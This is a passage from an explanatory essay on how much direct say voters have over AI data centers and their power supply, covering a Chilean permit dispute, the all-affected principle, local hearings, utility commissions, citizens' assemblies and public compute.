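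Google still received its first approval early in 2020. According to Climate Case Chart, opponents filed two legal claims that December over the project's effects on water and air. In 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit and told Google to account for climate change's effect on the aquifer, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Chile partially reverses Google data center permit over water use concerns*. By then Google had proposed switching from water to air cooling. That September, nearly five years after the vote, it dropped the original permit and said it would start again with an air-cooled design. AméricaEconomía reports that Google intended to use the same site.

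Tania Rodríguez, one of Mosacat's founders, told TIME that the vote "marked the turning point in negotiations with the company". Her account deserves weight because she took part in those negotiations, but she also has a reason to emphasize what her group achieved. The vote didn't prevent the first approval, and the court based its ruling on the environmental review, not the vote. The vote probably helped by showing Google that opposition went well beyond a few activists, which made a long dispute more likely.

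The residents won a change in how Google would cool its servers, but they gained no control over whether it could build there. The new design's drawback is that air cooling generally uses more electricity than evaporating water does.

### Is federalism the reason?

Federalism can't be the only reason voters have so little direct say. Residents did not get a binding vote on a data center in the cases from Ireland, Britain, China and Chile, none of which is a federation. Americans cast binding votes in dozens of towns in 2026, and ten states elect their utility commissioners. States could create these votes because they write their own constitutions and election laws, so federalism seems to have given American voters more direct control in that respect.

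It has also made responsibility harder to trace. A household in PJM's territory that wants data centers to bring their own power has to deal with a private grid operator, FERC, a state commission and perhaps a dozen other states. In Ireland, one regulator is responsible, though households can't vote it out.

The democracies in this group also leave the power grid mostly to specialists, and residents often go to court because they have no vote. This fits the idea that voters have little control wherever governments regulate infrastructure, but there are too few cases here to establish it. These countries rarely hold referendums on ordinary laws, so their voters have little direct say over most other subjects either.

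Switzerland is a federation whose citizens can force a national referendum on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures. In June 2024 about 69% of voters approved a law to expand renewable electricity. The vote wasn't about data centers, but it shows that voters can decide questions about a system as technically complex as a power grid. A country's rules on referendums may matter more for voters' say than whether it is a federation.

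## Should the public have more direct control?

Switzerland's example doesn't settle whether voters should decide on data centers. The usual argument for more public control has three premises:

1. The computing power and electricity of frontier AI companies affect people's bills, environment and future.
2. People affected by a decision should have a say in it.
3. The present channels don't give them one.

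If all three are true, people should have more say than they do now. They don't necessarily need a vote on every data center, because there are other ways to give them a say.

### Do these decisions affect people?

Data centers clearly affect electricity bills, but they don't always raise them. *Ratepayer Protections*, an advocacy guide from the AI Now Institute, says ordinary people are "regularly subsidizing" data centers' energy costs. That claim is more accurate for PJM's territory than for places where utilities had spare capacity. Households have a stake in both cases, since one whose bill might fall by $15 a month has as much at stake as one whose bill might rise by that amount.

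People who live near gas turbines breathe the exhaust whatever happens to the industry's total emissions. On the total, companies usually point to their gains in efficiency. Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, examined the sustainability reports of Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and the data-center company Equinix. The reports described cleaner growth and less energy per unit of work, but no limit on total demand. If a company halves the electricity each query needs and then serves three times as many queries, its total use rises by half:

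0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Gujral and colleagues want anyone proposing more data centers to show that expansion reduces the total burden on the environment. Few industries could pass that test, but the first premise doesn't depend on that test.

The effects on people's future are the least certain and possibly the largest. Anthropic warns of existential risks in its own share filing, and people who expect AI to cure diseases also think it will change everyone's life. But a single site matters much less than the technology, because a company that loses one can usually train the same model at another. Someone in Brazil may have a lot at stake in what models OpenAI develops, but almost nothing in whether it builds a data center in Michigan or Georgia.

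### The all-affected principle

Philosophers call the second premise the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim of Roman law that what touches everyone must have everyone's approval. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who revived it in 1970, thought it was probably the best general rule for deciding whom a democracy should include. He also saw that it could include people in other countries. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to take part in US elections because the results affected them so much.

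Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) shows that the most common version of the principle is circular. Suppose a town is deciding whether to accept a 1 GW data center. Households in the next state may pay more for electricity if the town accepts, but they are unaffected if it refuses. Who is actually affected depends on the result, and the result depends on who may vote, so nobody can list the voters beforehand.

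Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, compared with the present situation. The households in the next state would then get a vote whatever the town decides. But someone has to choose the options. The town could consider a gas plant, a prison or a nuclear waste store on the same land, and each would affect different people. If every option that someone might propose counts, the list of voters has no obvious end. Goodin accepted that his version would ideally mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since this is impossible, he suggested using international law to compensate people for harm from decisions made elsewhere.

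A narrower rule gives a vote only to the people a law binds. Zoning binds the town's landowners, so the town would be the right electorate. But this rule leaves out people whom a decision harms without binding them. Goodin's example is a fishing quota that restricts one country's fishermen but also changes how much other countries' fishermen catch. Maryland households that help pay for Virginia's power lines are in much the same position.

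In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin explains that local electorates once made sense because people had their most frequent and important dealings with their neighbors, so a vote among neighbors included most of the people affected. He thinks distance has become a poor guide to who is affected. Electricity is a good example, because households in New Jersey and northern Illinois depend on the same capacity auction.

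### One site, four electorates

The voters on a 1 GW site could be any of these groups:

| Who votes | What they have at stake | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The town | Noise, land, water, local taxes | Can ignore costs and benefits elsewhere |
| The utility's customers | Electricity prices and the risk of stranded costs | Can outvote the site's neighbors |
| The nation | National AI policy, jobs, security | Includes many people with little stake in the site |
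| Everyone the AI affects | The AI's long-term benefits and risks | No institution could hold the vote |

Even the last group leaves out future generations. Arrhenius (2015), in *Democracy for the 21th century*, points out that they will bear the burden of many present decisions but cannot vote on them.

The choice of electorate can decide the result. Suppose the site costs each of the town's 2,000 residents the equivalent of $2,000 a year in noise and lost views, and saves each of the utility's 2.8 million customers $1 a year. The residents would refuse it. In a vote among all the customers, they would lose by about 1,400 to 1, even though the total loss is larger than the total gain:

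- residents: 2,000 × $2,000 = $4 million;
- customers: 2,800,000 × $1 = $2.8 million.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, would weight each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. The residents would then hold 59% of the voting power and could stop the site. If each customer saved $5 instead of $1, the customers' total stake would be $14 million, and the residents would hold 22%.

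Weighting votes by people's stakes in the decision is fair in principle but probably unworkable here. Whoever measured the stakes would largely decide the result, and dollars are a poor measure of them. Angell and Huseby themselves argue that a poor community's loss of a place important to its way of life can outweigh a billionaire's much larger financial loss.

Dividing the decision is more practical. The town can decide on the buildings, a statewide body on electricity prices, and Congress on the AI. The United States already divides authority roughly this way, so the all-affected principle supports a less radical change than it first seems to. The largest gap is at the federal level, because Congress has left most decisions about compute to the companies.

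### Do people already have a say?

The third premise is too strong. Voters have fairly strong influence over land, weak influence over individual power contracts and almost none over compute.

People can also have a chance to speak without having much influence. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents on three public programs: a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a police camera program in Detroit, and Oakland's rules for overseeing surveillance. Agencies turned participation into meeting counts, coded comments and reports, but it mostly had little effect on decisions, with Oakland a partial exception. The documents may miss influence that nobody wrote down. The public comments on the Saline contracts seem to fit the same pattern of participation with little effect.

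Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, thinks calls for more public participation are mistaken because more participation would overlap with existing democratic institutions and wouldn't meet any real need to make AI decisions legitimate. Participation also takes time and money, which the people most in need of protection often lack. He adds that the public can overlook moral problems, and that more participation is the wrong remedy for injustices such as discrimination by software. He would rather make government agencies and executives more democratic.

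Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply that existing laws leave important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text doesn't decide whether a company may replace its translators with AI. By the same reasoning, a town's approval of a data center doesn't decide what OpenAI may train there. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay people to take part, which partly answers the worry about cost. They also think people deserve a hearing, even if it doesn't improve the outcome, because it treats them as equals.

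One experiment let groups change how an algorithm had divided goods among them. People found the process fairer when they had this power, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. That supports the case for participation, but it also suggests a risk that a company could hold a consultation mainly to make people feel better about a decision it had already made.

*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight common arguments against democratization while accepting that it may have drawbacks. On data centers, the two sides may disagree less than their titles suggest. Himmelreich's objection about the resources democratization requires is strong against asking residents to sit on a committee for every new model, but much weaker against adding a question to a ballot they are already filling in. His preference for better agencies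 would also support reforms to utility commissions.

### Experts and local vetoes

Another objection is that voters may prefer lower bills now to a reliable grid later. An elected commissioner could postpone a necessary price increase until after the next election. If a utility waits four years to collect $500 million and charges 7% interest, its customers end up owing:

$500 million × 1.07⁴ ≈ $655 million.

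Pettit (2004), in *Two dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, defends delegation on democratic grounds. He sees democracy as a way to give power to reasons that the whole public accepts as relevant, and people who share such reasons can agree to let an impartial umpire settle a dispute. A utility commission could be that umpire. But if it approves a contract with every page blacked out, the public can't tell whether it applied those reasons.

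*The urban right to AI* (2026) suggests that residents should control the aims and the acceptable risks, while experts contribute within those limits. For electricity, voters or legislators could decide that households must bear none of the loss if a data center leaves early, and the commission's staff could then calculate how much collateral this requires. This division of roles is less clear when a technical choice, such as how to allocate a power plant's cost, largely determines who pays.

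Local vetoes are a problem if each town refuses something that the wider region wants. In Ohio, 71% of respondents in the statewide poll favored a temporary ban, so there is little reason to think that towns were blocking what a majority wanted. Oregon has the opposite conflict, since Umatilla wants data centers that the state has paused. If a region wants a site that people living nearby oppose, it can offer them more money or better protection from noise before it tries to override them.

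### Who speaks at local hearings?

Public hearings are a poor way to find out what a town thinks. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) examines planning and zoning meetings on new housing in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. It identifies 3,123 speakers and matches 83% of them to voter records.

The speakers were about 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other voters. Women made up 43% of speakers but 51% of registered voters. Speakers had voted in about half of past elections, nearly twice the usual rate. In Arlington, the only town where the researchers checked property records, homeowners were 78% of speakers and 61% of the population.

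Speakers' opinions differed from other voters' even more than their ages did. Only 14.6% of comments supported the proposed housing, and 63% opposed it. In a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same towns chose to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable housing. The comparison isn't exact, because a person can support affordable housing in general and still dislike the building proposed next door, but the gap of about 40 points is large enough to matter.

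The researchers' explanation is that a new building burdens a few neighbors, while many people each benefit a little, including some who don't live in the town yet. Speakers' ages did not predict whether they opposed the housing, so attracting younger speakers might change little if the neighbors who dislike a project still have the strongest reason to come.

Speakers at California city council meetings show a similar bias. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, used AI to transcribe more than 25,000 meetings in 115 cities and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. About 62% of the speakers were non-Hispanic white, compared with 46% of other registered voters. Only about one registered voter in a thousand spoke in a given year, and meetings drew more speakers when land use was on the agenda.

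Making it easier to attend doesn't seem to solve this. Most of the cities had let people speak by phone or video during the pandemic, and 61 later stopped. Martin and Venugopal found that ending remote access reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change what kinds of people spoke.

Many people may not mind the imbalance. In a survey of 13,619 people in 57 cities, de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer found that respondents preferred to hear from homeowners and longtime residents. Telling them about the inequality made them only slightly more willing to hear from renters.

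These studies weaken the case for more hearings, but not the case for more votes. *Who Participates in Local Government?* found the bias in who attends hearings partly by comparing them with a referendum. The 2026 votes on data centers went the same way as many angry hearings, so the opposition in those towns did not come only from the people who attended meetings. *Race and Class Inequality in Local Politics* reports that higher local turnout is associated with more minority officeholders and policies that favor minorities. A referendum in November, when turnout is higher, should therefore represent a town better than a special election in April.

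### Changing how commissions work

If power contracts were public, outsiders could check a utility's promises, though they still would not get a vote. A commission could require the utility to publish everything in a contract except the price, and to publish the price after a few years. The AI Now Institute's *Oversight* goes further and proposes banning nondisclosure agreements from utility proceedings and requiring data centers to publish their electricity use every month, so that a town could compare actual use with what the developer promised.

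Disclosure requirements need to be backed by penalties. Phoenix requires a letter from the utility confirming that it can supply a proposed data center, but the AI Now Institute notes that the city cannot make sure the site keeps to those terms once it opens.

Publicly funded consumer advocates would help people use the published information. A $3 million office would cost Georgia Power's 2.8 million customers about $1 a year each. AI Now also proposes making data centers pay for independent studies of whether other customers are covering their costs. Consumer advocates helped win Ohio's tariff, but it's hard to tell from one case how much they would achieve elsewhere.

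States could also require a contested case for every contract above a certain size, perhaps 100 MW. This would have given Michigan's attorney general the hearing she wanted on the Saline contracts. But a hearing doesn't guarantee a better decision. Georgia's commission held one on a 9,885 MW expansion and approved the full amount despite its staff's warnings.

Delay is the main cost of a contested case. At 8% a year, the capital tied up in a finished $44 billion site costs:

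$44 billion × 0.08 ÷ 12 ≈ $290 million a month.

That exaggerates the cost of a hearing before construction, because the company would not yet have bought most of the chips. A firm deadline of a few months would be a reasonable compromise.

Electing commissioners would give voters a direct say in the 40 states that now appoint them. Georgia's voters have used elections to replace commissioners, but Alabama's elections have not led to a public rate hearing. If a state can make only one change, requiring open hearings would probably protect households better than electing commissioners.

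### Votes on sites and citizens' assemblies

The most direct reform would be to require voter approval for large sites, as Grove City and Janesville now do. Given November's results, such rules might work more like bans at first. They are too new to show whether developers will improve their offers or go elsewhere.

A state could let the town vote on the site and still require the utility commission to approve the power contract.

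A citizens' assembly lets residents chosen by lottery make a decision, or at least recommend one. They hear from experts and opponents over several days, and organizers can pay them so that people with jobs and children can come. This directly addresses the bias of public hearings. Wielinga and Buijsman note that people chosen by lottery may resemble the public more closely than elected representatives do, but that the public may be less willing to accept them.

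Citizens' assemblies have a mixed record. An Irish assembly recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. The result mattered because voters made the final decision. In France, 150 randomly chosen citizens proposed climate measures in 2020, but they had to rely on the president's promise to act, and the government weakened or dropped many of the measures.

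AI companies have tried similar methods. *Democratic AI is Possible*, by Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, describes Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps. In Anthropic's project, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for an experimental model. Anthropic chose the question and could ignore the answers, so the project was closer to research than to public control.

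An assembly would be most useful for a general question, such as how much risk households should bear to attract data centers. It would be a slow and expensive way to review individual contracts.

### Publicly or cooperatively owned compute

The public could also own some of the compute. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics for showing that communities can manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without privatizing them or handing them to the state. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear membership, rules that most of the people affected could help change, monitors who answered to the users, and heavier penalties for more serious offenses.

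A compute cooperative could work the same way. Universities, hospitals and cities would pay for a data center together, vote on how to divide its chips, and publish records of what each member ran. Free-riding would be a problem because anyone could use the models the members released without helping to pay for them.

Governments already share some computing power. The National AI Research Resource in the United States and Europe's EuroHPC give researchers access to publicly funded machines. In 2022, an international group called BigScience used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a large language model that anyone can download. The training took about 4 × 10²³ operations, about 1/250 of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in American state laws.

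Matching the companies would take far more money. A federal task force asked in 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years for the American research resource, while a single 1 GW site costs about 17 times as much:

$44 billion ÷ $2.6 billion ≈ 17.

A government could still afford one large training run. At $2 per chip-hour, the 69 million chip-hours needed for 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. But the government would also need the experiments, skilled staff and unpublished methods that make the companies' models good. T20's *Federated AI Commons ecosystem*, a policy brief for the G20 countries, proposes small models for specific tasks instead. These are much cheaper and could serve a hospital or a city well without competing at the frontier.

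Public compute gives people an alternative to the companies' AI, but no control over what OpenAI or Anthropic does with its own chips. It would give a government influence over the companies only if they rented some of it, since the government could then put conditions in the lease.

Public ownership of the electricity supply would affect more households sooner. The AI Now Institute cites figures showing that over three years, household prices at investor-owned utilities rose 49% more than inflation, while prices at publicly owned ones rose 44% less. These are relative figures. If inflation had been 10%, the increases would have been:

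- investor-owned: 10% × 1.49 = 14.9%;
- publicly owned: 10% × 0.56 = 5.6%.

The gap is large, but ownership may not explain all of it, because public utilities differ from private ones in their power sources, taxes and location. Public ownership also doesn't always give local voters control, as Memphis residents found when the TVA approved electricity for xAI.
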